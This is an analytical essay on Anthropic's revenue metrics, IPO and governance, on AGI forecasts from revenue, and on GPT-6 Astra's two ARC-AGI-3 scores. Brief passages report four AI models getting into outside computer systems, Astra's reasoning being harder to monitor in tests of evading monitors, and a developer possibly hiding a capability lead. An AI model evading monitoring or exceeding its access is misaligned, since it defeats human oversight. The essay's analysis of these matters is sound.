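### When a run rate matches revenue

*万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董, 2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, compares Anthropic's recognised revenue for 2025, about $4.6 billion, with the run rate of more than $9 billion that the company was announcing at the end of that year. The run rate is about twice the revenue, but the gap no longer looks suspicious once one works through the months.

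According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025), the run rate was $1 billion at the beginning of 2025 and $5 billion by August. Suppose it rose in a straight line to $5 billion in the middle of August, and in another straight line to $9 billion at the end of December. The average rate was then $3 billion for the first seven and a half months and $7 billion for the rest, which gives revenue for the year of:

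(7.5 ÷ 12 × $3 billion) + (4.5 ÷ 12 × $7 billion) = $4.5 billion

This is within about 2% of what Anthropic booked, so growth alone explains the gap.

MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* reports that Anthropic announced a run rate above $47 billion in May 2026. That is close to four times its second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, or $46.2 billion. The figures are close because multiplying a quarter's revenue by four gives the average rate over the quarter, and a steadily growing company reaches that average around the midpoint, which here was mid-May. The same reasoning applies to the last quarter of 2025. Anthropic booked about $2.05 billion, or $8.2 billion a year, a little below the $9 billion run rate it had reached by the end of the quarter.

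The announced run rates were consistent with the accounts, but they weren't necessarily good forecasts. The $9 billion rate was far too low for 2026, when Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months alone.

A single large purchase can also distort a run rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* explains that both companies multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, and that Anthropic adds monthly subscription revenue times 12. If one customer spent an extra $100 million during those four weeks, the run rate would rise by $1.3 billion, but the year's revenue would rise by only $100 million. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, compared the fixation on run rates to studying a kindergarten child's report card.

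The company also chooses when to announce a run rate, but it has less freedom with its accounts. The first public filing left third-quarter revenue blank, although Collins (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, calculated it from a statement that it was 86 times revenue in the last quarter of 2024. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that under US rules the June accounts would generally have gone stale on 13 November, so to list after that date, Anthropic had to supply September's figures first. The article found no sign that the company was hiding a bad quarter.

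The choice between run rate and recognised revenue can also matter in law, because some AI laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2025 Anthropic's run rate was twice that threshold, but its recognised revenue for 2024 was $386 million.

### Gross and net

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud providers differently, which makes their revenue hard to compare. A business that buys Claude through Amazon pays Amazon, which keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic books the customer's whole payment as revenue and lists the fee as a cost, a method called gross reporting. OpenAI books only the share it receives, which is called net reporting.

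Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*, gives the example of a customer who buys $1 of tokens through a cloud partner. Anthropic would count the full dollar as revenue, while OpenAI would count only its 20-cent share. The 20-cent figure may be out of date, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft changed seventeen days after he wrote. In October, Bloomberg still described OpenAI's method as net.

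US accounting rules permit both methods, depending on which company is the main provider of the service. Anthropic argues that the sale is its own because it sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud. According to 龙, OpenAI told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars, and Anthropic replied that it was following established rules.

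The prospectus makes it possible to estimate how much the method adds to reported revenue. Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through clouds in 2025 and paid roughly $351 million in fees, about 16% of those sales, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Without the fees, its revenue would have been $4.24 billion, about 8% lower.

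The effect has since grown. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud providers, and that fees to them and other sales partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. Subtracting that increase alone would cut first-half revenue by 17%. Gross reporting therefore makes Anthropic's sales look larger and its growth look slightly faster.

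Outsiders can't make the opposite adjustment for OpenAI. In the spring of 2026, The Decoder put OpenAI's run rate at about $25 billion and Anthropic's at $19 billion. A person familiar with the numbers told Albergotti that gross reporting would add as much as $8 billion, or almost a third, to OpenAI's figure. Investors who tried a conversion in October concluded they didn't have enough information to do it accurately.

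Press reports disagree even on OpenAI's unconverted run rate. Bloomberg reported in October that it was about $50 billion, while other reports put it at $70 billion, a level Bloomberg said the company expected to approach or pass by the end of the year. At $50 billion, a month of payments to Microsoft under their October 2025 agreement would have been about $830 million, not $1.2 billion. People familiar with the matter expected OpenAI to book about $35 billion in revenue for 2026. That is about half the run rate it hoped to reach by December, a gap similar to Anthropic's in 2025.

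### A slowdown on three measures

Anthropic's revenue grew by 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third. How serious this slowdown looks depends on the measure:

| Measure | Before | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% (second quarter) | 47% |
| Dollars added to quarterly revenue | $6.8 billion (second quarter) | $5.4 billion |
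| Growth on the same period a year earlier | 1,300% (first half) | 1,127% |

Quarterly growth fell by two-thirds. The dollars added fell by about a fifth, which Collins identified as the first such drop. The annual figure hardly changed because it still compared the third quarter with a period before the surge. A company could quote the last row to reassure investors while a short seller quoted the first, and both figures would be accurate.

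Quarterly growth of 47% looks less alarming when compared with earlier quarters. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives revenue of $1.382 billion for the third quarter of 2025, which means revenue grew about 48% in the final quarter of that year. At 47%, Anthropic had returned to that earlier pace, but from a base more than eight times as large. Revenue growing at that rate would still multiply by 4.6 in a year.

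Anthropic's revenue growth over the summer doesn't show that AI progress slowed by two-thirds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, blames mainly the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of its Opus model, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. He also mentions problems with data retention and claims that usage dips in summer. If he is right about quality, Anthropic's revenue fell short partly because competitors had improved their AI and taken some of its growth. Astra came out only in September, though, so it can't explain much of the quarter's shortfall. The $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity suggests that Anthropic may also have been short of computing power.

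Growth soon recovered. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026) reports a run rate of $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion, or 14%, in a month. Growth at that pace would compound to about 48% over a quarter.

### What investors paid

Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in its 2025 funding round and $965 billion in May 2026. By early October they were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) reports that some investors had cut that figure to about $1.5 trillion by the day of the public filing, after Anthropic disclosed some financial details at an investor event.

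The expected value fell by a quarter within about a week. The disclosures may have contributed, but technology shares were also falling generally, and the Nasdaq index dropped more than 11% between early October and the listing.

Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It sold about 980 million at $83, including some that belonged to the founders. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and a private placement with AMD, Nvidia, Google's parent and other companies raised $26 billion more. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17.

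At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which also includes shares it may have to issue later, for example to staff. The fully diluted value is about 43 times its revenue over the previous twelve months but only 19 times its October run rate. A fast-growing company therefore has a good reason to cite its run rate, which makes the same share price look less than half as expensive.

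### What the prospectus tells investors about safety

Anthropic tells investors that it must release increasingly capable models to attract customers and grow revenue. It also acknowledges, as The Indian Express notes, that stronger safeguards can delay new models and hurt its competitive position. Both statements are probably true, and together they imply that safety work can cost the company money in the short run.

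The filing also presents automation as a strength. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. The average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. Mowshowitz says the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. Judging a company by revenue per employee rewards such automation, because the figure rises when Claude does work that would have needed new staff. It rises just as much when that work is checking AI-written code, where a human reviewer might be worth the money.

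Safety has no measure comparable to revenue. Coverage of the filing breaks out what Anthropic spends on computing and sales partners, but gives no separate figure for safety work. Investors will see revenue every quarter, but may have to take the safety work on trust. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of pay, rewarding people for measured tasks leads them to put less effort into unmeasured ones.

One safety cost that can be roughly estimated is the revenue Anthropic would lose by enforcing its rules faster, since it keeps earning from customers while it investigates them. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Some of them were probably other AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic expects the share to fall as enforcement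 improves.

The company has accepted some delay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that it postponed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to protect its technology from theft. It also suspended some riskier tests and training after four of its models got into outside computer systems. In the filing, it warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The training delay is only modest evidence that Anthropic puts safety before revenue, because a stolen model would be a commercial disaster for the company as well as a possible danger to others.

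Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, to make it sound like a normal company. On his reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The prospectus does list 88 risk factors over 93 pages, the first of which concerns models that act in harmful ways nobody requested. But a long list of warnings also helps protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, so its length is weak evidence of what Anthropic will do.

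Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much stronger assurance on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as promising to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" and not to bend to business or political pressure. He argued that the money from the listing made that promise easier to keep. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman had argued nearly the opposite, giving AI safety as a reason not to go public in 2026.

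### Who could stop a launch

Anthropic's ownership structure leaves its new shareholders with little power. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, and any four of them can decide how it votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its board must weigh shareholders' interests against the public's.

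The board has strong protection against shareholder pressure. If it delayed a profitable model for six months and the share price halved, angry shareholders could sell their shares but couldn't replace the board, because the Trust controls a majority of the seats and the founders' share decides the vote on the others.

It is weaker if the founders want to launch. The Trust could replace its four directors with more cautious ones, but that would be a slow way to stop a release planned for next week. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, and doubts that the trustees are an AI safety body at all. Employees vote through special shares, largely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. They wouldn't get rich from that stock, but a higher share price would still mean more money for causes they care about.

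The founders' personal incentives are mixed. Each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, and each can dispose of 98% of their stock before losing their say over the Class F share. They have made non-binding pledges to give 80% away. A founder who had sold or given away nearly all their shares would lose little from a delay that hurt the share price, but they would also lose little from a bad decision, and shareholders still couldn't vote them out.

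Neither the founders' share nor the Trust reduces pressure from suppliers and customers. About half of Anthropic's commitments fall due by the end of 2030, an average of a little over $100 billion a year. Amodei's point about money has some force here. The proceeds of the listing and the private placement, added to what Anthropic held in September, come to about $237 billion, enough to cover more than two years of those payments without any revenue. The cost of a short delay is small by comparison. If a one-month delay postponed growth like October's by a month, Anthropic would lose about $830 million in each month it stayed behind, or $10 billion over a year.

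Anthropic can therefore afford to wait, at least for months. But it can't use its cash to stop customers who pay by usage from switching to a rival's better model in the meantime, and if Mowshowitz is right about the third quarter, some already have.

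## Forecasting AGI from revenue growth

If AI could do nearly all paid work, the companies selling it could in principle collect a large share of the world's income. Some forecasters therefore project when AI revenue would become comparable to the size of the world economy, assuming it keeps growing as it has, and treat that date as a rough forecast of AGI.

*AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a brief revenue extrapolation. Leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output, around the end of 2031. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster in the group, calls the method a decent proxy for when AGI will arrive, but he trusts it less than the group's main model, which extrapolates from what AI systems can do.

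### Why use revenue at all

Revenue seems harder to game than a benchmark. A developer can train a model on questions that resemble a test, but it can't easily get millions of customers to pay for work they find useless. Forecasting from revenue also seems to have a clear end point, whereas nobody knows which benchmark score would amount to AGI.

Both advantages are smaller than they look. A company can raise its revenue by selling below cost. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian summary of press reports, puts OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 at $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so it spent more than $2 for every $1 it took in. Much of that spending presumably went to research, but OpenAI was also cutting its prices.

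The end point is also unclear, because a price war could keep AI companies' revenue low even if their systems did a great deal of work. A comment under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another of the group's forecasts, suggests a nearer target, when AI coding revenue exceeds the combined income of all software engineers. Reaching it would be good evidence about software engineering, but not about AGI.

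A more serious problem is the assumption that growth will continue. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* points out that the same method, applied to Tesla in its best years, would have predicted that the company would take over the world economy. Young companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger. AI might be an exception because it could keep learning new kinds of work, but the forecast was supposed to establish whether it will. This is the main reason to treat revenue as much weaker evidence than a model of capabilities, which is at least meant to predict what would make the growth continue.

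A supporter can reply that unusually long growth would be informative, since few companies keep replacing their product with a much better one. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he would expect AGI sooner if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it only doubled. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was between five and six times what it had been a year earlier, which by his test is evidence for an earlier date.

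### How far the date moves

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* gives third-quarter revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI and about $17 billion for Anthropic. Together that is $27 billion, or $108 billion a year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, by a research group that tracks AI trends, puts world output at roughly $110 trillion, about 1,020 times as much. The time needed to close the gap is:

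years = log(1,020) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Counting from the middle of the quarter, in August 2026, the dates are:

| Yearly growth | Years to match world output | Date | Date for a tenth of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10.0 | August 2036 | Spring 2033 |
| 3 times | 6.3 | Late 2032 | Late 2030 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | August 2029 | August 2028 |

Changing the growth rate alone moves the date by seven years, while the starting figure hardly matters. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a run rate of nearly $70 billion for OpenAI, but later reports put it at $50 billion. Adding that $20 billion difference to the starting figure would bring the tripling date forward by only about two months. The two companies' different ways of counting cloud sales would also have little effect.

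Recent results could support any of the three rates, or none. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year and OpenAI's nearly threefold. OpenAI's revenue growth then paused, and its run rate at the end of November was the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

### What history suggests about growth

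In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI expected $13 billion of revenue for that year and projected that its revenue would multiply by 2.3 in 2026, 2 in 2027 and 1.6 in 2028, reaching about $100 billion. Epoch AI looked for precedents and found no company that had grown from around $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. The fastest American companies of the past fifty years, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took five. The best precedent was Nvidia, which more than doubled its revenue two years in a row, starting from about $28 billion.

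OpenAI is ahead of that plan so far. Growth of 2.3 times implies revenue of about $30 billion for 2026, and people familiar with its finances expected about $35 billion. Next year looks less certain, because the plan implies about $60 billion for 2027 and a run rate stuck at $50 billion would fall short. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections, so the company had evidently come to expect more than its old plan required.

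Anthropic has grown much faster than OpenAI planned to, though from a smaller base. If its revenue continued at October's run rate through December, its 2026 total would be about $53 billion, more than eleven times the $4.59 billion it booked in 2025. Other companies' past growth would have been a poor basis for predicting this increase. But world output is about 2,000 times that amount, and no company's history provides much evidence about growth on that scale.

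### Tying revenue to capability

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project tried to improve the method by linking revenue to capability instead of to time. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places AI models on one scale even if they took different tests. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability together. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it, and a more capable one should score higher. The size of a point is arbitrary, so a gain of 15 points is meaningful only relative to other gains.

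In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use revenue to forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This is a narrower milestone than AGI, though they expect it to speed up the research that leads there.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the current ECI at 161, rising by 15 points a year. It finds that the leading developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points:

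revenue = current revenue × 10^(ECI gain ÷ 15)

A gain of 3 points would therefore raise revenue by about 58%. The forecasters extend this curve to the revenue they guess a developer would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Unlike a trend line plotted against time, this forecast changes if a shortage of data centres slows AI progress or if AI starts to speed up its own development.

Taken literally, the formula implies that revenue grows tenfold every year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* tracks Anthropic's revenue into the range of $10 billion a year and finds growth that matches this rate. But Lifland and his co-authors expected a slowdown and assumed five- to sevenfold growth a year, equivalent to tenfold growth for every 18 to 21 ECI points. They chose this range by judgment, partly because the formula omits other influences on revenue, such as how much computing capacity a company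 devotes to its customers.

Kokotajlo's revenue-based forecast gave nearly the same date as his forecasts from two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on the length of tasks it can complete. This made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the uncertain inputs to all three methods, and the forecasters acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views. They give the most weight to the coding speed-up. Their overall median dates for an Automated Coder still range from November 2027 to January 2030.

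The formula can be checked against Anthropic's accounts. If the ECI rises steadily by 15 points a year, or 3.75 points a quarter, revenue should grow by 78% each quarter.

| Quarter | Growth implied by a steady ECI | Anthropic's actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 78% | 48% |
| First quarter 2026 | 78% | 132% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 78% | 144% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 78% | 47% |
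| All four quarters | 10 times | 12.3 times |

The formula was fairly close over the full year but badly wrong in every quarter. A forecast based only on the spring figures would have put AGI much too soon by the formula's own standard, and one based only on the summer figures would have put it too late.

Even if revenue tracked the ECI closely for several years, that wouldn't prove that capability drives revenue. Because the ECI has risen steadily, a tenfold rise in revenue per 15 points and a tenfold rise per year fit the data almost equally well. Their forecasts would differ only if the ECI sped up or slowed down, which is when a forecaster would most want to know which to believe.

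Equal scores don't guarantee equal revenue either. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the ECI. Anthropic's revenue run rate had reached $81 billion by the end of October, against OpenAI's $50 billion. This comparison is only suggestive, because the new Astra came out too late to affect those figures much and the companies count revenue differently. It will be more useful if the gap persists.

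Revenue can also grow faster than the abilities that matter for AI research. Second Thoughts discusses how reality compared with AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. At one point in 2026, leading companies' revenue was 80% of what the scenario predicted, but the speed-up in research from AI was only 17% of the prediction. Revenue later exceeded the prediction. Anyone who checked only revenue would have thought the scenario was nearly on schedule, even though its central mechanism, AI speeding up research, was far behind.

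### Economic growth of 10% a year

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, prefers to judge progress by the growth of the whole economy. In Patel's interview *Satya Nadella*, released on 19 February 2025 (Gizmodo, *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Pumps the Breaks on AI Hype*), he dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." He also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for the developed world, so he wasn't proposing an exact threshold. Microsoft had an interest in a demanding test, because at the time it would have lost rights if OpenAI declared AGI.

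An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in about seven years. Oxford Economics' *AI macroeconomic impact modelling* uses a baseline of 2.4% for world growth in the 2030s, and at that rate doubling takes about 29 years. Nadella's test has an advantage over revenue because it includes what AI does for the businesses that use it, which he expects to gain more than technology companies do. An AI developer also can't pass the test just by making an announcement.

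But the test would probably be met only very late. Even in Oxford Economics' "AI Breakthrough" scenario, which assumes faster adoption, world growth averages only about 3% in the 2030s. AI could change a great many jobs while growth stays far below 10%. Growth may also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* notes that over the previous decade, US growth exceeded 3.5% only in late 2021 and early 2022, as the country recovered from Covid.

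Some of the benefit would not appear in either revenue or GDP. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was giving American consumers $172 billion a year in value beyond what they paid for it. Company revenue excludes this value by definition, and GDP largely misses it because it counts goods and services mostly at their market price.

### When a developer keeps its best system

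The main objection to forecasting from revenue is that a developer may not sell its best system. It might use that system to speed up its own research, if building the next model sooner is worth more than whatever customers would pay. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing capacity and can either sell each unit or use it for research:

| Year | Units sold | Units for research | Revenue per unit sold | Total revenue |
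|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | $1 billion | $70 billion |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | $1.5 billion | $60 billion |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | $2 billion | $40 billion |
| 4 | 70 | 30 | $10 billion | $700 billion |

The models improve every year and customers pay more for each unit, but revenue falls for two years because the developer sells fewer units. If the developer builds AGI in the third year, anyone extrapolating from revenue at that point would conclude that AGI was getting further away. A regulator waiting for revenue to surge would start work a year after the system was built.

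Something partly similar happened in the autumn of 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in response, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. The methods they summarise don't include revenue, which they had added to their model less than three months before.

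Anthropic had meanwhile reported its summer slowdown in sales, so an outsider relying on the accounts would have pushed the date of AGI back in the same month that these forecasters brought it forward. The forecasters may have overreacted, since METR's estimate covers one company and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Even on his view, the slowdown in sales was a poor guide to what was happening inside the company.

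The best reply to the objection is that research costs money. If a developer with computing commitments as large as Anthropic's stopped selling, it would eventually need investors to pay its bills, so a complete withdrawal from the market is unlikely. A partial withdrawal is still possible, especially for a company with enough cash to cover a year or two of costs, and it is all that the first two years of the example require.

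Data on how developers use their computing capacity would help outsiders detect a lead that a developer was keeping secret. Stanford HAI estimates that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025 and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion. It divides the spending into research, running models for users, and an amount it could not assign to either. If research took a rapidly growing share while sales stayed flat, outsiders would have reason to investigate. But they would need the figures every quarter, and a developer hiding a lead would have little reason to publish them voluntarily.

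## GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

A newly released model has no sales record, so people judge it by its test scores. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle test, 62.7% and 99.9%. OpenAI advertised the higher one, and its president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era".

### What ARC-AGI-3 asks

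ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't help. The player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. An AI model learns little more from its prompt than that it is playing a game and should win.

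The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition follows co-founder François Chollet's view of intelligence. The games are therefore designed to limit how much prior knowledge can help. They rely on basic ideas such as objects, gravity, and inside and outside, and contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols.

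The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and deliberately made them unlike the 25 public ones. It believes developers' models had been trained on a lot of material resembling its two earlier tests. For instance, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

Each level's score compares the AI's moves with a human baseline:

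level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves and the AI takes 20, it scores 25% for that level. If it takes 50, it scores 4%, and the test stops it there. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, though a game's total cannot exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last level has five times the weight of the first. A system that finished only the first three levels, in twice the human number of moves, would score 25% × 6/15, or 10%, for the game. Because the ratio of human to AI moves is squared, scores can rise faster than the underlying skill. In the first example, cutting the AI's moves from 20 to 10 would quadruple its score for the level.

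The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The foundation dropped games that didn't meet this standard. The human baseline comes from the middle of the group who completed each level and excludes those who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the play logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but if the estimate is roughly right, even 62.7% is higher than a typical person would score, especially as the private games are harder.

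### Two harnesses

When the foundation revised its paper in April 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and within six weeks Astra more than doubled that to 62.7% with the same kind of minimal harness. Astra's other score, 99.9%, came from different software, so it isn't part of this comparison.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the two versions the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same bare interface, and the model carries forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter lets a model use its developer's own memory features. For Astra, these features preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories so that it could continue from them, which is called "compaction".

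In July, OpenAI had argued for these two settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Turning on the two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

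ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on games from the private set:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher at its lowest effort setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest with the Standard harness. Memory may also explain why Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning on the Standard harness, though this is only a guess. Without hidden reasoning, the model might do more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

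### Which score describes the model?

The best reason to use 62.7% is that it allows a fair comparison. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's 99.9% in a table beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and mentioned OpenAI's own harness in a footnote. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

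ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should solve the games under the bare conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. In ARC Prize's early tests, an elaborate harness built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. This gave it reason to distrust such harnesses, since much of the score can come from the work of the people who designed them.

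This objection is weaker against the Provider Adapter, because its two settings contain no advice about puzzles. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and outside developers can turn them on too. The foundation had predicted in its paper that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside developers' products. But the footnote's assurance that the changes do not target ARC-AGI-3 applies only to the settings, so it doesn't rule out training on similar games.

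There is also a good argument that the Standard harness is unfair to Astra. Human testers could remember what they had been thinking two moves earlier, but Astra has to play without its earlier reasoning. The harness applies the same rules to every model, but it may hurt OpenAI's models more than a rival's because OpenAI trains them to work with their earlier reasoning available.

The 62.7% score is therefore the better one for ranking Astra against Claude Opus 5, at least until both have run with their own developers' memory features. The Next Web reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so the true gap may be small. The 99.9% score is closer to what Astra can do for customers.

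The higher score is also more relevant to safety. Someone checking for a dangerous ability needs to know what a model can do under good conditions, and testing with a bare harness can make the ability seem to emerge later than it did. In July, Sol looked poor at these games, even though ChatGPT already used the settings that tripled Sol's public score.

The Provider Adapter also has a safety drawback, because it preserves hidden reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. Under the Standard harness, Astra left notes in its own compact code, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which an evaluator could at least try to read. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring.

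Neither score accounts for cost. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, which makes it more efficient than people by the test's own measure. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted plus $5 per game solved, so Astra cost roughly twenty times as much.

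### The "AGI era"

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. This is true with the Provider Adapter, where all six settings scored above 96%. With the Standard harness, Astra could still gain 37 points, so the test can separate models there.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. According to Tech Trenches, when reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" (the Microsoft clause had ended in April) and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

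Siegler concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI had become a marketing term. The incentives support his conclusion, because without the clause, declaring AGI brought OpenAI publicity and nobody had to verify the claim.

Other results from the launch were less impressive. OpenAI's own table listed Astra at 61.2, Sol at 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another score that combines many tests. OpenAI also left GDPval, its test of paid work, out of the launch materials, although its charter defines AGI by such work.

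ARC Prize praised Astra's progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", noting that ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, that the test measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of human intelligence. Passing the test is therefore necessary to meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI but may not be sufficient.

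Forrester complains that independent parties keep moving the goalposts for AGI. ARC Prize does plan harder tests, but it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI.

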